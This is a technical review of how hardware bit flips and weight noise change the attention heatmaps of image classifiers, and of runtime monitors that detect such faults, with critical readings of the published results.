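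The share inside the object is the sum of the positive values within its outline divided by the sum of all positive values. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses a rectangular box instead of the outline, under the name "energy game". A box is easier to draw but includes some background. The share shows whether the map has left the object, but not whether it has moved within it, such as from a dog's head to its tail. A uniform map would score 14% here, because the object covers 14% of the cells. Since healthy networks sometimes rely on the background, the change in the share is more informative than the share after the fault.

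Only the share of attention inside the object distinguishes the near shift from the far jump, and only because the object happens to extend to the right. The earth mover's distance directly measures how far attention has moved, as the least total movement needed to turn one map into the other. Averaged over the block's 20 cells, this distance is 2 cells for the near shift and 4 for the far jump.

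Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, offer a simpler correction that counts a marked pixel as a match if it lies close to a marked pixel in the other map. With a tolerance of one cell, 80% of the marked cells match after the near shift and 60% after the far jump. They wanted to stop shifts of one or two pixels from looking like major changes, but one cell of a 14-by-14 map covers 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph, so a shift of one cell may well matter. Tolerance also raises the chance level, because a random cell has a 21% chance of lying in or next to the healthy block, compared with a 10% chance of lying in it.

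A fault study needs more than one measure. The Jaccard index and the squared distance are a reasonable pair, because only the squared distance depends on the map values. Neither shows whether evidence was lost or added, so it also helps to subtract the maps before normalisation and report the total increase and the total decrease separately.

### Measures tested on altered images

Much of the experience with these measures comes from adversarial images, where the picture changes but the hardware works correctly. The same measures can be used for hardware faults, though typical scores may differ.

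Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, used squared distance and SSIM together to compare Grad-CAM maps before and after several attacks. A large distance with a low SSIM means completely different maps, and a small distance with a high SSIM means similar maps. They interpret a large distance with a high SSIM as attention moving to another area. They rule out a small distance with a low SSIM because SSIM approaches 1 as the distance approaches zero.

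The last two readings are doubtful. SSIM compares values at the same positions, so it should fall when a bright region moves elsewhere. A large distance with a high SSIM seems more likely to come from a change in overall strength. The combination described as impossible, a small distance with a low SSIM, can also occur. If the only bright cell in a 14-by-14 map moves, the squared distance is 0.01 and SSIM over the whole map is 0.08.

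The DeepFool attack, which looks for the smallest change to an image that will alter a network's answer, succeeded on every image for the convolutional networks, but many of the heatmaps stayed very similar.

An older study shows why the chance level matters. In *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018) attacked 38,245 photographs that an InceptionV3 network had classified correctly. They kept the cells with the highest values in each 8-by-8 Grad-CAM map and calculated the average Jaccard index separately for attacks that changed the network's answer and attacks that failed. The last column of the table adds the chance level from the formula above.

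| Cells kept, out of 64 | Answer changed | Answer unchanged | Unrelated maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

The maps moved further when the answer changed, whatever the number of cells. The rise in the score from 0.61 to 0.68 between 20 and 30 cells is almost entirely due to chance overlap. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1, the two scores are 0.52 and 0.53. The maps also moved considerably when the attack failed, so a shift alone was weak evidence of a wrong answer.

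### A radio-signal detector as a model of procedure

A radio astronomy study has a good procedure for comparing maps, although it doesn't involve hardware faults either. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (Imran, 2026) tests a network that searches telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. Imran added artificial signals to real recordings and used Grad-CAM to investigate why the network missed some of them.

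For each recording, Imran computed one map with the added signal and one without it, then subtracted the clean map to remove what the background contributed to both. The maps came from an intermediate layer with a 16-by-16 grid, because the final layer's 8-by-8 grid was too coarse to locate a thin line. In a bit-flip study, the photograph would stay the same and the researcher would subtract the healthy network's map from the faulty one's.

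Imran knew the path of every added signal and could therefore test whether the change in the attention map followed it. The test divided the average change along the true path by the average change along the paths of other samples. Imran decided beforehand that a ratio above 1.3 would count as attention to the signal. The ratio was 2.81 for pulsed signals, even though the network had failed to detect them. For steeply drifting lines, the ratio was 1.06, which was inconclusive because all twelve paths were too close together for the other paths to be a valid comparison.

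The equivalent for an activation fault would be the area the error can reach, which follows from the sizes and strides of the later filters. A researcher could test whether the map changed more inside that area than outside it. This test works only if the area is smaller than the map.

Imran also tested whether the highlighted regions mattered to the score, by erasing them and running the network again. The criterion, also set in advance, required erasing the top three regions to remove at least half of the signal's effect on the score in at least 9 of 12 samples. In the three groups of detected signals, this happened in only 3, 4 and 7 samples. Erasing six regions removed 68% to 85% of the effect on average, compared with at most 12% for random regions, but Imran tried six only after seeing the data. The paper reports both results, so readers can see that the six-region result still needs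 confirming.

After a hardware fault, a heatmap could show the same bright patch over the foliage for two different reasons. Covering the leaves in the photograph and running the network again could help to show which one applies. If a faulty weight makes the network respond too strongly to leaves, covering them should weaken the wrong answer. If a bit flip has put a huge value in a cell that happens to lie over the leaves, covering them should make little difference, provided the same flip recurs in the second run.

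As a last check, Imran compared the maps with those from a network with randomised weights. The rank correlation was 0.029, which suggests that the maps depended on what the network had learned, though maps of random noise would also give a correlation near zero. Each group had only twelve samples, and Imran chose some groups for their extreme scores, so the study is more useful for its method than for its estimates of effect size.

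### Controls for a fault study

A fault study needs a baseline for how much its maps vary without a fault. Running the healthy network twice on the same photographs provides one, and any score below a perfect match between those runs comes from the software. As a further check, if the maps differ for photographs that the fault doesn't affect, something is wrong with the comparison.

Measuring faults that leave the answer unchanged is as important as measuring those that alter it. Without them, a researcher might find that the map moved in 90% of wrong answers and miss that it also moved in 90% of right ones. The two groups should contain faults of similar size, since a larger fault is more likely to change both the map and the answer. The maps from before and after the fault also need to be for the same class.

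A second explanation method can show whether the shift depends on how the map was made. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, compared full-precision networks with versions whose weights they had rounded to fewer bits, which changes the weights without any fault. They used Grad-CAM and LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. For MobileNetV2 with 8-bit weights, the average SSIM was 0.80 with Grad-CAM but 0.33 with LIME, so a study using only Grad-CAM would have found a smaller shift than one using only LIME. Random sampling in LIME may explain part of the gap, but it can't be a large problem in every network, because DenseNet161 scored 0.98 with both methods.

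When rounding changed the answer, the Jaccard index between the top 20% of pixels in the two maps was generally below 0.12, where 0.11 is expected by chance. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the network was using different evidence. However, the two maps may have been for different classes, such as pizza and steak, which alone could explain the low overlap.

Results need many faults as well as many images, because a thousand photographs run through a network with one faulty weight test only one fault. An average can mislead because most bit flips have no effect. If 95% of maps are unchanged and 5% have no overlap, the average Jaccard index is 0.95, the same as if every map had shifted slightly. Showing the whole distribution avoids this. Blank maps, like NaN results, need a separate count because correlation is undefined for a map whose values don't vary.

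## What experiments have found about faults and attention

Few published experiments have all these controls. Wasim and colleagues come closest to testing hardware faults and attention together, but their main aim was to train networks that tolerate bit flips, and heatmaps were secondary.

### A classifier that starts from text

Wasim and colleagues used CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers and gives similar lists to a picture and a caption that match. For each ImageNet class, they asked the language model GPT-3 several questions, ran its descriptions through CLIP's text encoder and averaged the results. They used the 1,000 averages as the starting weights of the network's final layer. The other layers started from random weights as usual, and all the layers then trained together.

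They tested each network with single bit flips in the activations of its convolutional and linear layers, which do 90% to 95% of the computation. They injected 4,096 flips per layer, more than 4.3 million in total. The table shows eight of the 14 networks. The gain is the factor by which the text-based start reduced the average change in loss after a flip.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, text-based | Gain, last layer | Gain, whole network |
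|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.43% | 57.28% | 7.92 | 4.67 |
| VGG-16 | 73.45% | 72.96% | 14.43 | 9.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.60% | 69.68% | 2.87 | 1.91 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.64% | 74.84% | 4.48 | 2.96 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.98% | 76.18% | 4.47 | 2.85 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.87% | 71.83% | 3.92 | 2.43 |
| Swin-V2-T (transformer) | 80.97% | 80.02% | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| FocalNet-S | 82.01% | 82.52% | 4.73 | 3.50 |

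The gain of "up to 14×" in the paper's abstract is for the last layer of VGG-16. Across all 14 networks, the average gain was 5.5× in the last layer and 3.6× overall, though Swin-V2-T hardly improved. The two VGG networks averaged 9.2× overall and the five ResNets 2.6×. Wasim and colleagues attribute this difference to ordinary VGGs being more fragile to begin with.

Accuracy fell by about 0.3 percentage points on average, but the two deepest ResNets lost more than 1.7 points each. For ResNet-50, the loss disappears when the least confident classifications, those with a Top2Diff below 15 points, are excluded. On four smaller datasets, accuracy rose slightly in most cases, and the overall gains were between 1.3 and 2.85.

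One experiment tested whether the text itself helps by training ResNet-50 with three different starts for the new final layer. Random numbers gave an overall gain of only 1.09, the simple caption "a photo of a [CLASS]" gave 3.28, and the GPT-3 descriptions gave 3.93. The text clearly matters, but the case for the longer descriptions is weaker, because the same GPT-3 method gave ResNet-50 a gain of only 2.96 in the main experiment, which used different GPUs for training. That difference of 0.97 is larger than the 0.65 between the simple caption and the GPT-3 descriptions.

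Wasim and colleagues attribute the gains to smaller values in the final layer, and the FP32 format supports this explanation. A class score of 20 has the exponent field 10000011, and flipping any one of the five zeros makes the score at least 16 times as large. A score of 0.5 has the field 01111110, and only flipping the top bit increases the score by at least that factor.

This explanation for the reliability gains would not also explain steadier heatmaps. The largest gains are in the last layer, which comes after the final feature maps, so a bit flip in one class score leaves those maps unchanged. A network could therefore become much more reliable in this layer without its heatmaps becoming any steadier.

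### Pictures of the damaged networks

The paper shows Ablation-CAM maps of ResNet-50 for three photographs, of an admiral butterfly, a Welsh springer spaniel and an African hunting dog. The supplement from Wasim and colleagues adds pictures from the same three classes for ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, and a picture of a knot for each of the two VGG networks. Each of the 14 combinations of network and picture has maps of the ordinary and text-based versions before and after the errors. According to the paper, the ordinary ResNet-50's focus moves away from the object, while the text-based network's stays on it.

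The paper gives no score for any of these maps and doesn't say how the pictures were chosen. The captions give the correct class but not the damaged network's answer, so a reader can't tell whether the maps that moved come from images that the damaged network misclassified.

It is also unclear what damage the ResNet-50 figure shows, because its caption describes a single bit flip while the text describes 2,000 random errors in weights "for visualization purposes". In the experiments by Geissler and colleagues, a random flip in an FP32 weight changed ResNet-50's answer 1.8% of the time. A single random flip would therefore usually have no visible effect, and a picture of one that did would show an unusual case.

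With 2,000 random flips, by contrast, about 62 would hit a top exponent bit, and most of those would turn a small weight into a huge one. If the flips acted independently, the chance that none of them would change the answer on its own is about 1 in 10¹⁶. Even for a network with a third of the failure rate, the chance would be about 1 in 170,000, so the text-based network would almost certainly have broken down too. Yet its maps reportedly stayed on the object. The errors may have been milder than random FP32 flips, since PyTorchFI can also write ordinary random values into weights. Or the text-based network may have given wrong answers while its maps for the original class still looked normal.

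Wasim and colleagues write that both networks received the same perturbations. But the networks have different weights, so the same flip can have different effects. For example, flipping the third-lowest exponent bit multiplies a weight of 0.05 by 16 but divides a weight of 0.5 by 16. One set of errors might happen to harm one network less than the other, and only a comparison over many random sets would rule that out.

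These pictures show that a damaged network's heatmap can move off the object. They are weak evidence that text-based training prevents this, and they don't show how often it happens.

### Noise on every weight

Chakraborty, Dipto and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Explainable AI (XAI) Techniques*, do give scores, but for a different kind of damage. They added a little random noise to the trained weights and compared the top 10% of pixels in the maps before and after. They tested a VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet and a shallow network with four convolutional layers that they trained from scratch. The task was to tell cats from dogs in a collection of 7,390 pet photographs, a fifth of which were test images.

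They tested four explanation methods: Grad-CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and PEEK. LRP passes the score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit. PEEK measures how varied the feature maps are at each location. The table gives the mean Jaccard index for each method. Unrelated maps would have an index of about 0.05.

| Method | VGG16 | Shallow network |
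|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | about 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| PEEK | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| LRP | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A Jaccard index of 0.64 means about 78% of the top pixels stayed the same. In the shallow network, only about 11% of Grad-CAM's top pixels stayed the same, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is robust in deep networks but not in shallow ones, because the last feature maps of deep networks hold more stable information.

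Several details make these numbers hard to interpret. The results section describes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the methods section and the captions describe Laplacian noise, which produces large values more often. One caption gives LIME's mean on the shallow network as both 0.12 and 0.21. The paper describes Grad-CAM's mean on that network only as similar to PEEK's.

A more serious gap is that the paper doesn't report how accurate the networks were after the noise was added. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, while a common rule for initializing networks gives the weights in VGG16's deepest convolutional layers a standard deviation of only about 0.02. Training changes that value, and Chakraborty and colleagues may have scaled the noise to each layer. If they didn't, the noise could easily have been larger than the weights, and the network may have performed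 no better than chance. In that case, an index of 0.64 would be a bad sign, because the heatmap would have stayed nearly the same while the classifier stopped working.

The comparison between methods isn't entirely fair either. Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid over the picture, so its top pixels form large patches that can still overlap well after a small shift. LRP gives each pixel its own value, so a shift of one pixel can remove most of the overlap. LIME samples at random, so its maps would differ somewhat between two runs on the same fault-free network. These differences don't explain why Grad-CAM did much worse on the shallow network.

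Two further tests, on networks without noise in their weights, gave conflicting results on how well Grad-CAM finds the pixels that matter. Chakraborty and colleagues compared four methods by blacking out the 10% of pixels each ranked highest, and VGG16's accuracy fell furthest, to 34.7%, with Grad-CAM. When they added noise to the top-ranked pixels instead, accuracy fell least with Grad-CAM.

### Why noise is a poor substitute for a flip

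Noise changes every weight slightly, whereas a bit flip changes one weight, sometimes by a huge amount. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) notes that a flip in a signed integer format can change a weight by about half of the whole range. In FP32, the change can be far larger. By comparison, the largest of a hundred million draws of Laplacian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would typically be only about 0.65.

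Noise and bit flips also affect Grad-CAM differently, because its heatmap is a weighted sum of many feature maps. Suppose 512 maps contribute equally at some cell, and noise gives each contribution an independent error of 10%. Most of these errors cancel, and the sum is off by only about 0.4%. If a bit flip instead makes only one contribution 1,000 times as large, that feature map supplies 66% of the sum, and the heatmap mostly shows where that map is active.

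Cancellation may partly explain why Grad-CAM was steadier on VGG16. Its last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps and the shallow network's has 64, so errors in the shallow network have less chance to cancel. The calculation is too simple to explain the whole gap, since noise also builds up from layer to layer.

The noise result therefore can't be used to predict what a single flip would do to the same network. A flip in a low mantissa bit would leave the map almost unchanged and give a score much higher than 0.64, while a flip in the top exponent bit could change the map completely.

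### What happens when the weights are random

Replacing the weights altogether is a harsher test. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), before most of the work on faults and heatmaps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output layer back to the first, until every layer was random. After each step, they compared the new heatmap with the original. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. A map that hardly changes after the network has lost what it learned can't be explaining that learning.

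Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed, since their maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed when the upper layers were random. It works like an ordinary backward pass but discards negative values at every ReLU, and its maps tend to look like sketches of the edges in the picture. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed.

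For studying hardware faults, knowing which methods fail the test is more useful than knowing which pass. A researcher who used guided backpropagation might see a sharp outline of a dog even after severe damage to the last layers, and conclude that the network's attention had survived. A method that passes produces maps that respond to massive damage, but it may still miss a single flip, which changes only one weight among millions.

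A map could depend strongly on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels, so passing the test does not establish that the map is faithful to the model. Other researchers have sometimes treated a pass as if it did. *Exploring interpretability in deep learning prediction of successful ablation therapy*, a study of treatment for an irregular heartbeat, cites the test as showing that Grad-CAM can support tasks that need faithful explanations.

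Binder and colleagues made two objections to the test. First, an explanation made of random noise passes easily, because a new random map never resembles the old one. Second, randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact, so channels that were strongly active before remain so and will probably contribute a lot to the new output too. Some resemblance between the maps is then correct, and a method shouldn't be penalised for it.

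The second objection applies to faults late in a network. If a flip damages one classifier weight in ResNet-50, the feature maps don't change, so an attention map that still highlights the dog may accurately show that the network still detects it.

A heatmap can also change when the network's answers don't. *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019) describes a way to edit a network so that Grad-CAM produces the same flat map for every picture. The edit adds a filter to the last convolutional layer with weights of zero and a very large bias, so its feature map has the same high value everywhere and outweighs the others. Changes in the next layer cancel the filter's effect on the scores, so accuracy stays the same. A random flip is very unlikely to produce such a precise cancellation, but the example shows that a changed map does not prove a changed decision.

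### Wrong answers with a normal heatmap

Security researchers have also drawn heatmaps for networks with flipped bits. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) examines attacks that flip a few chosen bits in an 8-bit network. The attacked network behaves almost normally on ordinary pictures but gives the attacker's chosen answer when a picture contains a hidden signal. The paper's Grad-CAM maps for ImageNet pictures compare the healthy network on the original picture with the attacked network on the same picture containing the hidden signal.

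The heatmap moved to the signal when it was a visible patch in the corner. When the signal was a faint change spread over the whole picture, the heatmap stayed on the main object, much as in the healthy network, even though the attack was designed to produce a different answer. The paper concludes that inspecting heatmaps would expose the first kind of attack but not the second.

This is direct evidence that a network with flipped bits can have a normal-looking map and a wrong answer. It is weaker evidence about what the flips do to the map, because the picture changed as well as the weights. Separating the two effects would require two more maps, one of the attacked network on the original picture and one of the healthy network on the altered picture. In the faint-signal attack, the optimisation changed only the final layer's weights, so the feature maps for any given picture were identical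 to the healthy network's. The flips could affect the heatmap only by changing how much weight each feature map received. A fault in an early layer could change the feature maps themselves. The paper gives no similarity scores for the heatmaps.

Explanations can also be used to choose where to inject faults. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) used an explanation method to rank the weights of a VGG16 by their contribution to the output. At the same bit error rates, flips in the top-ranked weights reduced accuracy most, followed by flips in the largest weights and then random flips. The ranking evidently identifies weights that matter, but it was computed on the fault-free network, so it doesn't show where attention goes after a flip.

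Well-chosen sign-bit flips can severely reduce a floating-point network's accuracy, although random ones rarely matter. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), three sign-bit flips reduced the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, by 99.6%.

### Satellites and object detectors

Satellites are a good place to study accidental bit flips because radiation is much stronger in orbit and cheap commercial chips often lack error correction. In *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built an emulator that converts the pattern of a particle strike on a memory chip into flipped bits in a running network. They applied it to ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 classifiers for aerial scenes and to a YOLOv5 object detector, using the memory layout of a real satellite's computer. When they flipped each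 bit in turn in the ResNet-50 for a set of 45 scene types, they found that the sensitive bits were mostly in the first few layers, with another group in the middle.

The researchers then flipped 100 bits at a time and repeated this 1,000 times for each pattern. The falls in accuracy must be relative, since the largest exceeds the network's original accuracy of 92.0%.

| Pattern of the 100 flips | Fall in accuracy |
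|---|---|
| Radiation model, isolated flips and clusters | 47.8% to 96.1% |
| Radiation model, isolated flips only | 31.3% to 56.2% |
| Random flips without a model of the memory | 0.9% to 1.4% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the extra harm from clusters to sensitive bits lying close together in memory. That doesn't explain why isolated flips in the emulator did at least 20 times as much damage as random flips. One possible reason is that the emulator also flipped bits in data other than weights, such as the scales of INT8 layers.

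In the YOLOv5 detector, a single critical flip was enough to make objects disappear or produce false detections. A heatmap could help explain such errors by showing whether the feature maps still respond to a ship the detector missed. If they do, the fault probably affected the later steps that turn features into boxes. Otherwise, the damage came earlier. Clusters of flips would be especially interesting to map because neighbouring bits in memory often belong to the same layer and perhaps the same filter. Their errors might therefore gather in a few feature maps, which could shift a heatmap more than the same number of scattered flips would.

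### From pictures to a rate

Direct evidence shows that a network with damaged weights can produce a heatmap that moves off the object, as in the hunting-dog picture, and that a network with flipped bits can give a wrong answer while its heatmap stays on the object. The pictures from Wasim and colleagues and from the attack study do not show which is more common after an accidental flip.

It wouldn't take much computing to measure how often the attention map shifts when a bit flip makes the answer wrong. At the failure rate Geissler and colleagues found, injecting 10,000 random single flips into the FP32 weights of a ResNet-50 would change about 180 answers. That would be enough to estimate the share of wrong answers with a shifted map to within about 7 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The remaining runs would show how often the map shifts when the answer is right. Computing the faulty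 maps would take about 20 million extra runs of the network with Ablation-CAM, or 10,000 backward passes with Grad-CAM.

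## Detecting faults while the network runs

The experiments so far compare a faulty network with a healthy one. A network in operation has no such reference, so an alarm has to compare each run with what is typical of healthy runs. It could use attention maps or, more directly, the network's internal values.

### How a map-based alarm would work

Before deployment, engineers would run the healthy network on many photographs and store a profile of the maps for each class, such as the average and spread of each cell. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes and 7-by-7 maps, these profiles would contain 98,000 numbers and take about 0.4 megabytes in FP32, compared with 102 megabytes for the weights. While the network runs, the software would compute the map for the network's chosen class, compare it with that class's profile and raise an alarm if the difference passed a threshold.

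Rerunning the network after an alarm can help find the cause. If the same image gives a different result on a second run, the likely cause is a transient fault. If the result stays the same, the software can reload the weights from a protected copy and try again, and a different result then suggests a weight fault. If the alarm persists after both steps, the cause is either a permanent defect or an unusual photograph, and a run on another chip can tell those apart. For runs that end in infinity or NaN, Geissler and colleagues also suggest switching to another classifier or stopping the vehicle. The delay is often acceptable. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) argues that detecting a catastrophic error often matters more to an application than resuming quickly afterward.

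The closest existing systems look for other problems. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict a driving network's steering error from its heatmaps, and reported preliminary results. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye Attention Maps for Safe Autonomous Driving Systems*, turned each attention map into a confidence score, assuming that uncommon maps go with unexpected conditions. At best, their system predicted 98% of misbehaviours in a driving simulator, up to three seconds ahead. The causes were bad weather, poor light and deliberately introduced defects, but not bit flips.

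Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used heatmaps that show concepts instead of image regions. Each cell records whether the network's internal representation of a photograph is closer to one concept, such as "wheels", than to another, such as "ears". The monitor compares a new photograph's heatmap with stored summaries of correct and incorrect runs, and flags the photograph if its heatmap is closer to the incorrect ones. For a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the monitor was right about 80% of the time, both for ordinary mistakes and for adversarial images.

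### Why the reference is hard to find

A class profile is a poor substitute for the healthy map of the same photograph. A dog can appear anywhere in a picture, so the average map for "dog" is probably a broad patch near the centre, and the healthy map of a dog at the edge would differ greatly from it. A threshold loose enough to accept that map will also accept many maps that a fault has shifted.

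With video, the previous frame can serve as the reference, because the scene changes little in a thirtieth of a second. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite work from 2019 and 2022 that uses this similarity to detect errors. The method suits activation faults, which affect one frame. A weight fault causes a jump only once. After that, both frames being compared come from the damaged network and may agree.

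A third option is to interrupt the camera feed now and then with a stored photograph whose fault-free attention map is known. This gives an exact reference, but the test can detect only faults that last until it runs. It also makes the attention map unnecessary for detection, since the software could compare the feature maps directly, digit by digit, and miss fewer faults.

Unusual photographs, such as those taken in fog or darkness, also change the attention map. The ThirdEye monitor relies on this effect, but for an engineer looking for hardware faults, the resulting alarm would be false. Some faults, such as a flip in an output bias, leave the map unchanged, so no threshold on the map can detect them.

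Grad-CAM takes much less arithmetic than a backward pass through all layers because it stops at the last convolutional layer. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *BITSHIELD* that a full backward pass takes about as long as another inference. In a ResNet-50, the classifier weights can replace the gradients, so the map takes about 100,000 multiplications, compared with roughly four billion for the network. In VGG-16, the backward pass has to cross three large layers, which adds less than 1% to the arithmetic but requires reading almost 90% of the network's weights a second time. Software for running finished networks often can't do backward passes at all, which is a more practical obstacle.

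### Checking the range of values

A value monitor checks for abnormal numbers in the network without using the attention map. The simplest version is a range check, which compares activations with fixed limits. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) introduced Ranger, which uses such limits to correct errors. In 2021, Geissler and colleagues tested how well the same limits detect errors.

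In one study, about 143,000 ImageNet training images were run through each healthy network to record the smallest and largest activations at many points. During the tests, any value outside these limits counted as an alarm. For weight faults, precision (the share of alarms that came with a wrong answer) and recall (the share of wrong answers that came with an alarm) were both above 99% in ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. For activation faults, recall stayed very high, but precision fell to 98% in ResNet-50 and further in the other two networks, because some values outside the limits didn't change the answer.

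The method works so well because harmful flips in FP32 usually create values far above any normal activation. It should work much less well on INT8 activations, because an 8-bit number can't leave the range of its format, and designers usually set that range close to the range of normal activations.

Every run behind these precision figures contained an injected fault, so the figures don't account for false alarms on a healthy network. Geissler and colleagues checked for these separately and found that no test image crossed a limit. But they used only 1,000 ImageNet images, and even if the true false-alarm rate were 0.3%, about one in twenty tests of that size would show no crossings.

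Each limit is the highest value recorded at that point on the training images. If new images resemble these, the chance that one of them exceeds the limit at a given point is 1 in 143,001. With about 50 points in the network, a rough upper estimate is that one image in 2,900 would raise a false alarm. Doubling every limit would reduce this rate further and would still catch a value of 10³⁷.

A check for values above the limit will miss NaN, because any comparison between NaN and a limit is false. The program should instead check that each value is within the limits and raise an alarm if that check is false.

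### Quantiles and sums

Checking every activation takes time and misses faults that shift many values slightly. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems by summarising each layer. Its monitor adds up each feature map, sorts the sums and keeps eleven of them: the smallest, the largest and the nine that divide the list into tenths. It compares these quantiles with their range on healthy images. It then uses a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about thresholds, to detect whether something is wrong.

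A bit flip in memory typically raises the largest quantile a lot, while noise, blur or low contrast in the photograph changes many quantiles a little. The monitor can therefore usually distinguish a hardware fault from a poor photograph, which isn't possible from a shifted attention map alone.

Few of the quantiles were necessary. In ResNet-50, the full monitor used 583 values from 53 layers. A reduced one used three values from three layers and still found 99.5% of the silent data corruptions, with a precision of 96.7%. The extra computing time was as little as 0.3%. Summing a feature map discards all location information, so detecting these faults evidently doesn't require knowing where in the picture the damage is. An engineer can also read a decision tree directly, which weakens the argument that monitoring needs heatmaps to be understandable.

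About two-thirds of the test cases seem to have been faulty. If so, a precision of 96.7% means that roughly 7% of the fault-free cases raised an alarm, a higher rate than the precision might suggest. Most of the confusion involved noisy images, so an alarm restricted to memory faults would probably do better.

Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, summed all of each layer's feature maps into a single number and flagged a fault when that sum exceeded its fault-free average by more than six standard deviations. They tested this with 4,160 faults, made by flipping random bits in the FP32 weights of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The method caught 98.5% of the wrong answers. It also stopped about 1% of the faulty runs whose answers were still right. These count as false alarms, although the weight was damaged and might have caused a wrong answer on the next image.

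Some faults change the answer while leaving the sums normal. To find them, Turco and colleagues added a check on Top2Diff, the gap between the top two classes. If the gap is small, the system runs a set of stored test images and compares the answers with the known healthy ones. The overhead in the table is based on their finding that about 5.5% of healthy images trigger this test.

| Test images per check | Wrong answers caught | Dangerous faults caught | Extra computation |
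|---|---|---|---|
| None (sums only) | 98.53% | 17.22% | Very small |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% | 28% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% | 116% |

In the first row, the sums detect nearly all the wrong answers but only about a sixth of the faults that can cause one. A few faults, mostly in the top exponent bit, affect almost every image and cause most of the wrong answers. Many others cause a wrong answer only on an occasional image, and the sums rarely detect them.

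With 21 test images, the system spends more time on testing than on its actual work. Turco and colleagues describe the overhead as moderate, which is fair for one image but not for 21. Since weight faults persist, running the test images on a schedule, perhaps once a minute, would take less time and delay the alarm only briefly. Neither arrangement detects a transient activation fault, which is gone by the time the first test image runs.

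### A gradient check and a trained detector

Chen and colleagues designed BitShield against deliberate bit flips, but its check would also respond to accidents. It measures how strongly the last layer's weights would have to change to turn the network's answer into a random guess. Computing this for every layer would roughly double the running time, so they use only the last. For an ordinary final layer followed by softmax, the gradient has a simple size:

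size = Σᵢ |yᵢ − 1/C| × Σₖ |hₖ|

Here yᵢ is the probability of class i, C is the number of classes, and hₖ are the inputs to the last layer, which in a ResNet are the averages of the final feature maps. The left-hand sum measures confidence and lies between 0 and 2. The right-hand sum has no upper limit and is close to what Turco and colleagues monitor. The check therefore responds to much the same signs as a combination of feature-map sums and Top2Diff, despite its different origin. It would not detect a fault that changed a confident "dog" prediction to an equally confident "cat" prediction without changing the sum of the features.

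BitShield takes its limits from the training images and then widens them. Without widening, it flagged 0.2% of the ordinary test images for one network and 6.9% of the images from unfamiliar datasets for another. At the default setting, these rates fell to zero and 1.3%. BitShield increased running time by 2.5% on average, though the increase reached 8.2% for a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes.

In the paper's main result, BitShield mitigated 97.5% of simulated attacks. This figure includes attempts in which the attacker found no usable bits, about a third of the total, so it is not a detection rate. Of the attacks on weights that went ahead, the gradient check caught 2,225 out of 2,412, or 92%. The attackers knew how the defence worked and tried to avoid it, so accidental flips with an equally large effect may be easier to detect.

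Chen and colleagues also draw attention to the program's machine code as a target, in addition to weights and activations. On average, 2.9% of the code bits they tested could reduce a network to random guessing when flipped alone. An accidental flip is unlikely to hit one of these bits, since their ImageNet ResNet-50 had only about 22,000 of them, compared with more than 25 million top exponent bits in its weights. BitShield protects the code with a checksum, a short number calculated from the code that almost always changes if the code does.

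In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) moved the monitoring into the chip. Counters next to the arithmetic units record statistics for each layer, including the share of zeros, the weight of the distribution's tails and the difference from a stored healthy profile. A small trained detector then classifies the network as damaged or undamaged. It was 91.3% accurate with 4.2% false alarms for a single random flip, and 97.4% accurate with 2.9% false alarms for eight flips.

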